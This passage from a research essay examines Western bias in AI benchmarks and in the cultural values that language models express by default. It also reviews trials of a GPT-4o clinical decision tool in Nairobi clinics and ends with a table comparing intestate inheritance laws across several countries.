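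- **Powerlessness:** researchers and users have to accept scores whose terms they cannot change.
- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's idea of a good answer becomes the standard for everyone.

Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable, a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, because the leading companies could change the system but have not. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the work, and the two organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This shows that a leading developer can gain influence over a test, but Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise or that the arrangement raised its score.

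A developer can openly raise its score by spending more on compute. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute to do well on a single test, ARC-AGI. A university in Kampala could not have afforded that, however good its ideas were.

An important argument for shared tests is that they let outsiders prove themselves. Without them, a buyer who has never heard of Moonshot AI or Zhipu AI would have to rely on reputation, which favours OpenAI and Google. Arena's voters do not know which company's model wrote an answer until they have voted. In July 2023 its top five models were all American. Three years later, nine of the top 40 were Chinese, with Kimi K3 in tenth place. The Chinese developers rose even though the rules mostly came from the United States and American closed models were receiving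 most of Arena's data.

The other 31 models in the top 40 were all American. France's Mistral and South Korea's Upstage also entered models in 2026, but being able to enter did not give them the compute and engineers of the largest American and Chinese companies. The Chinese example therefore shows that common rankings do not keep capable outsiders out, but it is little help to the researcher in Kampala, whose model is best at something that barely counts in the rankings.

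Branford and Kraft may also overstate how much the field depends on a few shared tests. Deshmukh reports that 63.2% of the benchmarks highlighted in model releases were each used by only one developer. Researchers are therefore freer than the theory suggests, but companies can also choose tests that make their models look good.

### When official rules rely on existing tests

Eriksson and colleagues, who work for the European Commission's research centre, list several places where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks. Benchmarks are expected to inform the Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. They will also help officials decide which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities" and so pose systemic risks. Developers of those models have extra duties.

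The EU AI Act does not name particular tests, but a company still needs evidence that officials will recognise, and running a well-known benchmark is cheaper than designing and defending a new one. COMPL-AI, a set of technical tests based on the Act's legal obligations, makes this easier. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a Kenyan firm that wants European customers may have to do well on these tests even if the results are poor evidence of how its product works in Nairobi.

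American influence is less direct. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary and tells organisations to measure risks without prescribing a benchmark. Deshmukh, a researcher at an Indian think tank, argues that American standards and testing practices have nevertheless become the default template for other countries. This opinion article does not count how many governments have copied the framework, but the mechanism it describes is plausible: a regulator with few specialists can adopt a foreign framework quickly, and the easiest tests to use with it are those American companies and universities have already published.

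Deshmukh calls the alternative "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that a country's own institutions can design and check the tests it relies on. This matters because even a well-made imported test can miss local biases. Studies in India have found caste and religious stereotypes in language models that the usual Western fairness tests capture poorly. A recruitment tool could pass a test for race and sex bias and still rank applicants lower for having Dalit surnames.

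## Whose values and viewpoints models express by default

Many requests have no correct answer. If a woman in Lagos asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing parents, its advice will give more weight to some values than to others. To find out which values a model favours when nobody tells it whose to adopt, researchers usually give it survey questions that social scientists wrote for people.

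### Ten questions and a map

Most of the questions come from the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's measures to place countries on a map of cultural values. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, and two indexes. One index measures political priorities, such as free speech versus order, and the other measures whether people think children should learn independence or obedience.

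The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress security and conformity, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and personal autonomy. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and national pride, to secular-rational ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that distances on the map show similarity, not rank, and that the United States is unusual in being strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies.

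To place a country, researchers put its average answers on a common scale and combine them, with fixed weights, into one score for each axis. They score a model's answers with the same formula, then measure the straight-line distance between the model and the country. A model at (4, −2) and a country at (1, 2) are 5 units apart.

The best-known result comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues' *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, updated 2024). They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer the ten questions as "an average human being", and compared the answers with those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20 units) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression. But the United States was not among the three nearest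 countries for any of the four newer models, so "Western" describes their defaults better than "American".

### Chinese models in the same half of the map

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, August 2026) repeated the test with 12 mostly small models, including four from China. Ten gave enough answers to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expressive half. The table shows seven of them.

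| Model | Developer's country | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

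On these figures, GPT-4o is 0.8 units from Qwen2.5 7B but 3.1 units from GPT-4o-mini, which the same company made. The two Qwen models are 4.8 units apart, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan. The models consistently lean towards self-expression, but a model's exact position is weak evidence of where its developer is based.

Some of the spread may come from treating a single model as if it were a country. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two other models always answered 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. A country's score averages the answers of people who disagree. If 70% of its people answer 10 and the rest answer 5, the average is 8.5, so a model that always answers 10 looks more extreme than a country where most people give the same answer.

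Of the other two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries, so safety training can remove the answers most useful for placing a model on the map.

Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much each answer varied when they repeated or reworded the question, and divided this by how much the models differed from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so it is hard to tell the models apart on those questions. This doesn't mean the Western lean is noise, because the ratio would also be high if all the models gave nearly the same answer, even one far from Jordan's.

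### Wording, language and an assigned country

The tone of a prompt can greatly change the values a model expresses. When Nguyen and Ahmad made their instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral, Mistral 7B shifted by up to 2.4 units, while Qwen2.5 3B shifted by only 0.1. On average, both tones moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values.

Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country has a larger effect, but one less consistent across countries. Tao and colleagues found that for GPT-4o, this cut the average distance to the country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and to Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. The instruction helped for 71% of countries and territories, so a user in one of the others would get a less accurate answer by naming their country.

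Prompting a model in another language is a less reliable remedy. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, argue that a model that can write in a language does not necessarily express the values of that language's speakers. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, asked models 100 questions about food, festivals and manners in English and in Chinese. Chinese prompts moved the answers towards East Asian customs instead of making them neutral. The size of any such bias is uncertain because the study relied on AI judges, which disagreed widely. One judge rated 10% of GPT-4o's 100 English answers free of cultural bias, while another rated 99% of the same answers free of it.

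### From survey answers to advice

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, and its survey answers may not predict what it writes. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models with more than 2,400 pairs of sentences about Nepali society. One sentence in each pair stated a stereotype, such as that Tharu men are suited to farming and not to study, and the other contradicted it. The models' measured bias was 0.36 to 0.43 when they rated their agreement with the sentences, but about 0.75 when they completed sentences. Bias in the agreement ratings was a weak and often negative predictor of bias in the completions.

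A study of advice nevertheless finds a lean similar to the one on the map. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to three frontier models, including GPT-5.4, for users in ten countries and in seven languages, and compared the 840 answers with each country's survey results. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey results, about half a standard deviation of the scores. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was wider on marriage and gender roles. The lean reversed on workplace authority and for Japan, where the advice reflected an old stereotype of the country instead of its present values.

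### Where the defaults could come from

Tao and colleagues suggested three causes for the Western lean: the English prompts, the mix of training text, and the American development team's values. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text alone explains it, because the Qwen models were trained on a lot of Chinese text and still landed in the self-expressive half. They suspect the questionnaire, which consists of ten questions in English. Their case is incomplete because AceGPT, which could have tested the theory, was left without a position by its refusals. A Chinese developer's model may also have been trained on a lot of English text, since English is the most common language on the web.

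Separating the causes requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change while keeping the rest the same |
|---|---|
| Training text | The languages and countries that the text comes from |
| Human raters | The countries of the people who write or compare answers |
| Company policy | The rules about what counts as a good answer |
| Western models' outputs | The model whose answers the new model learns from |
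| Survey method | The language, wording and form of the questions |

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came close to isolating the effect of the training text by comparing seven base models, trained only to continue text, with the chat versions that the same companies made from them. They gave each model short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen2.5 was almost even-handed about China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The chat versions from the three Western companies were less favourable to China than their base models, while those from three of the four Chinese companies were more favourable.

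That pattern could be chance, since seven coin tosses split at least six to one about one time in eight. The base models may also have had leanings that the test did not bring out. When the Qwen chat model had to explain its reasoning first, its choices split almost evenly. The experiment also measured sympathy for countries, not the values on the map. Still, it gives good reason to look beyond the original training text. It does not show whether the pattern came from deliberate company policy or was a side effect of training for something else, and companies publish too little for outsiders to find out.

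The people who rate models' answers during training may be one source of the models' default values. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 count in which 75% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were American and 16% Indian. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews studies in which models trained on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. But many raters work in poorer countries under a company's instructions, which may matter more than the raters' nationality. The direction of the change also varies between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that further training made Llama more likely to put a person's preferences above cultural norms, and made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to do so.

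*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values of Llama and Qwen models through training. Most of the change came early, when the models learned from example answers. On questions about immigration, training a small Llama model on people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 raised its probability of taking a neutral stance by 38 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a different set of examples. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed the models' values less, because both answers in a pair tended to express similar values, which gave raters little choice between different ones.

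The GPT-3.5 result shows how one company's defaults can pass into another's model, and removing opinions from the training data may not prevent it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Llama model to favour opposing American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each copy then answered 5,000 questions from a set of mathematics, general-knowledge or reasoning problems, and smaller models were trained on those answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models' opinions leaned the same way as those of the copy whose answers they were trained on, even when those answers covered only mathematics. The effect was weakest in a small Qwen model. The experiment compared American groups, not countries, and the Llama copies were slanted on purpose, so it shows that opinions can pass between models this way but not how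 much this explains Qwen's position on the map.

A model's default viewpoints could reinforce themselves when later models learn from its text. Widely used models produce more of that text, and Liu and colleagues found that training exaggerates an imbalance. If most examples favoured one group, the model's answers favoured that group even more often than the examples did. If each generation of models learned only from the last and doubled the odds of the majority view, a 60% majority would become 75% and then 86%. In practice, developers mix in other data, and the exaggeration mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. A slant can also be hard to remove. A balanced set of example answers erased it, but balanced pairs of answers left most of it in place. The slant that spreads need not be Western, because developers now base most new derivative models on Qwen, whose leanings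 could spread in the same way.

Changing the form of the questions tests the last explanation. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the ten survey measures into everyday situations. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) uses statements from debates and scores models on the scales of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist. One of these scales measures how far a society accepts unequal power. In that study, Qwen came close to Chinese values on every scale, while DeepSeek resembled American models on several. Hofstede's scales measure different things from the map, so both results can be right, but it would oversimplify either one to say that Chinese models have Western values.

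### Twenty million comparisons of places

Default viewpoints also include opinions about places. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. Each question named two places and required the model to pick which had, for example, smarter people, better bread or better "vibes". They asked about every pair of 197 countries in both orders, which took 38,612 questions for each of the 311 topics. A country gained a point if it won both times and lost one if it lost both times. The researchers also compared states, cities and neighbourhoods.

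The model ranked rich countries, along with China and India, high for smart people, and put most African countries in the lowest group, with Chad last. Western Europe ranked high for art and bread, with France first in both. In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model called people more beautiful in neighbourhoods that were whiter or wealthier. But poorer countries could rank high for things they were well known for. Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica for vibes, and Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music.

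The rankings cannot show how strong these preferences are. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1. At that setting, a 60% leaning toward one of two answers becomes a 98% chance of choosing it, so slight and strong preferences can produce the same map. Forced choices also hide hesitation, although about 16% of the country comparisons still ended in ties or refusals, mostly on insulting topics such as ugliness. When the researchers asked ChatGPT an open question about the best country in the world, it explained several criteria before listing countries, but all the countries it listed were rich and most were Western.

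All the questions were in English, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The researchers justified using it by showing that it differed from the larger GPT-4o in only 3% of choices, but they checked this on only one question, about which countries are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people. The two models may agree on that question because published rankings exist, and still disagree on more subjective ones, such as those about vibes.

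The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), goes further than the evidence. Kerche and colleagues did not compare their rankings with outside data, so they cannot tell whether the model exaggerates inequalities or repeats them. They offer plausible explanations, such as a shortage of English text about some countries, but did not test them.

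### Does AI make people write alike?

If a model's defaults enter the emails and essays people write with it, users outside the West could come to sound more Western. Tao and colleagues warn that an employee might unintentionally express more trust in others, or more support for gender equality, than they feel. They also cite research in which writing with a language model briefly changed people's opinions. But their experiment tested survey answers, not people's writing.

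A proper test would have people in two countries write on the same subjects with and without AI, and would measure how much each group's style changed. Suppose unaided Indian essays average 0 on a scale of style and unaided American essays average 10. If the averages with AI are 4 and 9, the gap has halved, and Indian writers account for four fifths of the change. A measure of similarity alone would show the smaller gap but not which group had changed more.

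*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a Chinese model, showed different cultural perspectives, and that the match between a user's culture and the model's affected how well they did creative work together. A field study based on reports from supervisors and their subordinates supported this. The research measured creative performance, not writing style, so it supports the idea that defaults matter at work but does not show that they make Indian or Nigerian writing more American.

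### What a better default would be

A model that matched each country's average values would not suit everyone in that country. Suppose 60% of a country's people answer 1 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable and 40% answer 10. The average is 4.6, which nobody chose. A gay student in Amman may want advice from a tolerant model because it differs from what the neighbours would say, and a default based on Jordan's survey results would take that choice away. The map studies did not ask users which values they wanted.

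National averages also go out of date, and people often belong to more than one culture, as Mihalcea and colleagues note. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that models represent differences between countries better than changes within a country. A model told to answer as a Japanese person may therefore describe the Japan of an earlier generation.

This is a good argument against assigning people values by nationality, but a weaker one for keeping the present defaults. Tao and colleagues point out that many people need English for work and would still like to express their own values in it. These users can tell the model what matters to them, which avoids the errors that come from naming a country, but they first have to notice that its answer reflected somebody else's priorities. A user in Accra has to correct the model in this way more often than one in Helsinki.

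## Medicine outside the West

A model's defaults also affect questions with correct answers, because the correct answer can depend on where a patient lives. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Africa. Some communities vaccinate children against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, earlier or later than usual because clinics are hard to reach. Skin diseases look different on darker skin. Cancer patients typically see a doctor much later than in the West, which changes what the doctor should do at the first visit. Clinics also have different drugs and equipment.

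Rich countries outside the West have their own medical guidelines too. When Japanese clinicians adapted an American test for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a reviewer rewrote part of the scoring guide on bowel cancer to fit Japan's screening programme. People in Japan take a stool test every year and have a colonoscopy if it is positive, whereas many Americans have a colonoscopy as their first test.

### A child with a fever

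In an invented case, a mother brings her four-year-old daughter to a clinic in Nairobi. The girl has had a fever of 39 °C for two days and has no cough. Ten days ago the family came home from a two-week visit to the girl's grandparents near Lake Victoria, where malaria is common. Nairobi has little malaria.

| Step | A default from American practice | What this clinic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Ask about trips abroad; there were none, so malaria seems very unlikely | Ask about trips to malaria areas inside Kenya |
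| Measurements | Ask for a blood pressure reading | Measure the upper arm to check for malnutrition |
| Tests | Send blood to a hospital laboratory | Do a rapid malaria test on site |
| Treatment | Give fluids and acetaminophen for a probable virus | If the test is positive, give the drug that Kenya's guidelines recommend and the clinic has in stock |
| If she gets worse | Call 911 | Name a hospital the family can reach and arrange transport |

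The second row follows the practice of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions Penda gives its AI tool, including one not to expect blood pressure readings for children under 12. Penda's clinicians also routinely note whether a patient has been to a malaria zone.

The American defaults would all be reasonable for a child in Ohio. The question about travel matters most because the later steps depend on it. Without information about the trip, a model will probably suggest rest and fluids, but malaria can kill a young child within days.

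A model that knows only that the patient is in Africa could make the opposite mistake. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed 9,347 patients at Penda's clinics. About 60% had a feverish or infectious illness, but clinicians prescribed malaria drugs to only 59 patients. Thirteen of those 59 had tested negative or had not been tested.

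The local rate of malaria also changes what a test result means. Suppose a test detects 95% of infections and is wrongly positive for 5% of uninfected patients. If 40% of feverish children at a lakeside clinic have malaria, a positive result is correct 93% of the time. At a Nairobi clinic where only 1% of feverish children have it, that falls to 16%. The girl's trip puts her risk closer to that of the lakeside children, so a model needs both the local rates and her history.

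### Exam questions from Africa and India

AfriMed-QA tests models on medicine as African doctors learn it. It has 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors, who came from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. Ten thousand are questions that patients might ask. Professors in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa supplied the hardest part, a set of 3,910 multiple-choice questions. Olatunji and colleagues told clinicians who wrote questions to use African sources and avoid material for the US licensing exam.

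They compared scores on the professors' questions with scores on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US exam. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) allows a similar comparison with MedMCQA, which has questions from Indian entrance exams for specialist training.

| Model | Compared with | US questions | African or Indian questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
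| GPT-4o | Africa | 88.1% | 79.3% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Africa | 83.3% | 77.7% | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Africa | 57.5% | 56.3% | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Africa | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | India | 88.8% | 84.5% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | India | 95.6% | 90.0% | 6 |

The best models had the largest gaps, apart from one very small model. Eight of the 29 models did better on the African questions, some only slightly. If the African questions were just harder, weaker models should usually have done worse on them too. Strong models may have learned more from Western medical texts, or some of the US questions may have been in their training data, since these have been online for years.

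Scores within Africa varied even more. GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan questions correctly, 73% of the Nigerian ones and 70% of the South African ones. But all 54 South African questions were about children's medicine, on which models generally scored lower, so the choice of subjects can affect scores more than the country does.

GPT-5 did not close the gap between scores on the US and Indian questions. It made 61% fewer errors than GPT-4o on the US questions but only 35% fewer on the Indian ones. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the Indian answer key, which would limit any model's score. Small gaps are also hard to measure because reported scores for the same model vary. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) implies that GPT-4o scored 91.0% on the US questions, about 3 points higher than Olatunji and colleagues report.

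*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) gives a highest score of 85.7% on AfriMed-QA, compared with GPT-4o's 79.3% a year earlier. If both tests used the same questions, models improved considerably in that year. The newer score is still about 10 points below GPT-5's on the US exam. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better on both.

### HealthBench and its critics

An exam question usually gives the model all the information it needs, but the mother in Nairobi might not mention the trip unless asked. OpenAI's HealthBench therefore tests whole answers to realistic conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors who had worked in 60 countries helped build it.

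The doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets it. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum available.

For the girl with the fever, doctors might give 10 points for asking about travel to malaria areas, 7 for recommending a malaria test and 3 for listing danger signs, and subtract 8 for suggesting an antibiotic without a reason. An answer that recommends the test, lists the danger signs and suggests the antibiotic earns 2 of 20 points, or 10%. Without the antibiotic, it earns 10 points, or 50%, even though it never asks about travel.

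*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases, uses a stricter rule. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. This stops a model from collecting points for many thin answers, but an answer could still pass if it leaves out the most important question. Two AI models grade the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen that doctors supervise.

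HealthBench is broader than a US exam because it involved doctors from 60 countries, but that does not make each criterion valid in all of them. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that HealthBench's criteria are not formally linked to medical guidelines or the strength of the evidence. The doctors chose the points for each criterion themselves, without explaining why one counts for more than another.

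*Position* (2026), a paper on AI and treatment outcomes, partly answers this objection. It reports a check of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, against guidelines. Of the 985 criteria about clinical matters, 881 were supported by a guideline and 28 contradicted one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did most of the checking, and after allowing for its errors, the paper estimates that at least 86% of the clinical criteria were supported. This is reassuring about the medicine in general, but a criterion supported by one country's guideline may still conflict with Kenya's.

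Doctors also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between doctors and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the analysis cannot separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency in each doctor's own judgments.

Reviewers working on the Japanese adaptation found more basic faults. They flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from the original criteria, compared with about five from translation. In one conversation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria gave 7 points each for advice on other conditions and general lifestyle, while others in the same list took points away for straying from the question, so a developer could lose points for a good answer.

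Newer tests can draw on narrower sources. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses 184 criteria based mostly on British and American guidance and acknowledges that they may not suit other health systems.

### An American model in Nairobi's clinics

Penda's clinics have tested an American model on real patients. Most of their staff are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then see patients on their own. Penda's AI Consult runs in the background and sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis. The reply is green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

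Penda adapted GPT-4o by writing instructions, without retraining it. The instructions covered diseases in Kenya, the clinics' own procedures and local guidelines, and included examples of each colour. Staff then adjusted them so that the tool would not recommend tests the clinics could not do.

In one case, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a child of two and a half who had been vomiting. The tool flagged that a blood test also showed anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnosis. In another case, the tool recommended against an antibiotic for a toddler with ordinary diarrhoea, and the clinician removed it.

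Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of its clinicians the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

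Many treatment errors remained even with the tool. The paper estimates that the tool prevents one treatment error per 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The study has several weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it, helped to analyse it and chose the panel of doctors who rated the visits. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than they would by chance. The panel rated visits by reading clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

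### What the randomised trial found

Agweyu and colleagues tested the same tool with stronger methods between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two doctors from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each possible case without knowing whether the clinician had used AI, and a third decided if they could not agree.

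Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and in how many patients each group saw at each clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so a smaller effect could exist. The plausible range is from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

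The tool did improve some parts of care. When the Kenyan doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a treatment plan receiving a higher rating were 71% greater with AI. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04. But the tool did not change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients or gave malaria drugs without a positive test.

One reason may be that clinicians often ignored the advice or followed only part of it. The Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. Another reason is that most patients at these clinics recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves few failures to prevent.

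Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who, with the tool's help, caught a heart murmur in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had missed the murmur, the baby might have seemed well for another two weeks, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

These studies are good evidence that Western models can serve clinics in poorer countries. An American model with local instructions improved Kenyan clinicians' work at a price the clinics could afford. It is still uncertain whether the tool makes patients healthier, and other clinics may not get the same results. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, and an earlier rule-based system without AI had already raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A rural clinic with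 paper records would have more to gain but would find the tool much harder to install.

PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the Nairobi trial, has started a smaller trial in Nigeria with a toll-free hotline, according to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*. This trial may provide more evidence about patients who have only a phone.

### Why advice fails, and what would fix it

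A model can fail the girl with the fever because it lacks knowledge, answers as if she lived in another country, or gives good advice in a form the clinic cannot use. Changing one thing at a time helps to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The advice is wrong even when the model knows the clinic is in Nairobi, but right when it can read Kenya's guideline | Supply the guideline with each request, or train on local medical text |
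| Wrong default | The advice becomes right once the model knows where the patient is and where she has been | State the location and resources in the instructions, and have the model ask about travel |
| Poor local integration | The advice is right, but it comes too late, asks for an unavailable drug or goes unread | Change the software, the alerts and staff training |

Wrong defaults seem to be common. In the AfriMed-QA study, ordinary users gave GPT-4o's answers 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness but only 1.9 for reflecting local conditions. Clinicians, however, rated its exam answers just as highly when the questions needed African expertise as when they didn't. This suggests that the model could have included more about African medicine in its answers to patients. But the two groups rated answers to different questions, and many of the patients' questions may not have needed local detail.

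Even with Penda's instructions, the model used in Nairobi lacked some knowledge. Clinicians asked for Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure, and for advice that used locally available drugs. Giving a model extra medical training does not always improve its answers. On the African professors' questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 74%, while OpenBioLLM, a medical model of the same size based on Llama, scored 67%.

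Penda's hardest problems were with integration. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of the tool, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically but was sometimes too slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. This version reduced treatment errors by only 4% in its first month, which could have been chance. The reduction reached 13% after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left serious alerts unresolved. A more capable model would not have fixed any of these problems. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because clinicians needed quick replies.

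### Who can approve, check or replace the model

Kenya's Ministry of Health and an ethics committee approved the first study, and an ethics committee and county authorities approved the trial. But the country's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided the tool was outside its remit, so Penda and the researchers were mainly responsible for checking it.

Penda can do much of this work itself. It stores the notes and the model's replies, and its instructions to the model are public. It can also switch models, because the tool needs only a general model that follows those instructions. But Penda cannot inspect GPT-4o or keep a copy. The trial used the May 2025 release, and if OpenAI withdraws that release, nobody can run the tested system again. The trial's results would then be weaker evidence about any replacement.

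A new model may be better on average but worse at something that matters locally. Penda can check for this using what it calls shadow mode, in which the model reviews real visits and the software records its alerts without showing them to clinicians. Doctors can then compare the new model's alerts with the old one's before anyone relies on them. If they reviewed another 1,000 red alerts, they could be fairly sure of detecting a rise in unsafe advice from 4% to 8%, but not from 4% to 5%.

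An open-weight model would let the clinics keep the exact version they had tested, though somebody would have to run it. In 2024, using a small model could mean a large loss of accuracy, because most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored between 40% and 60% on the African professors' questions. Newer small models are probably better, but a clinic would need to test them on its own cases.

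Few clinics have engineers like Penda's or a team of doctors to review alerts. A health ministry could keep a private set of local cases, including children with fevers who have and have not travelled, and test every new version on it once for all clinics before they switch.

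## Law, teaching and research outside the West

Each country makes its own law, whereas malaria is the same disease in Kenya and India. Suppose a man with no debts and no living parents dies without a will, leaving a wife, a son, a daughter and $240,000 that belonged to him alone. Who gets the money depends on where the family lives.

| Law that applies | Widow | Son | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
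| England | $240,000 | $0 | $0 |
| China | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | $30,000 | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| India, Hindu family | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| India, Sunni Muslim family | $30,000 | $140,000 | $70,000 |

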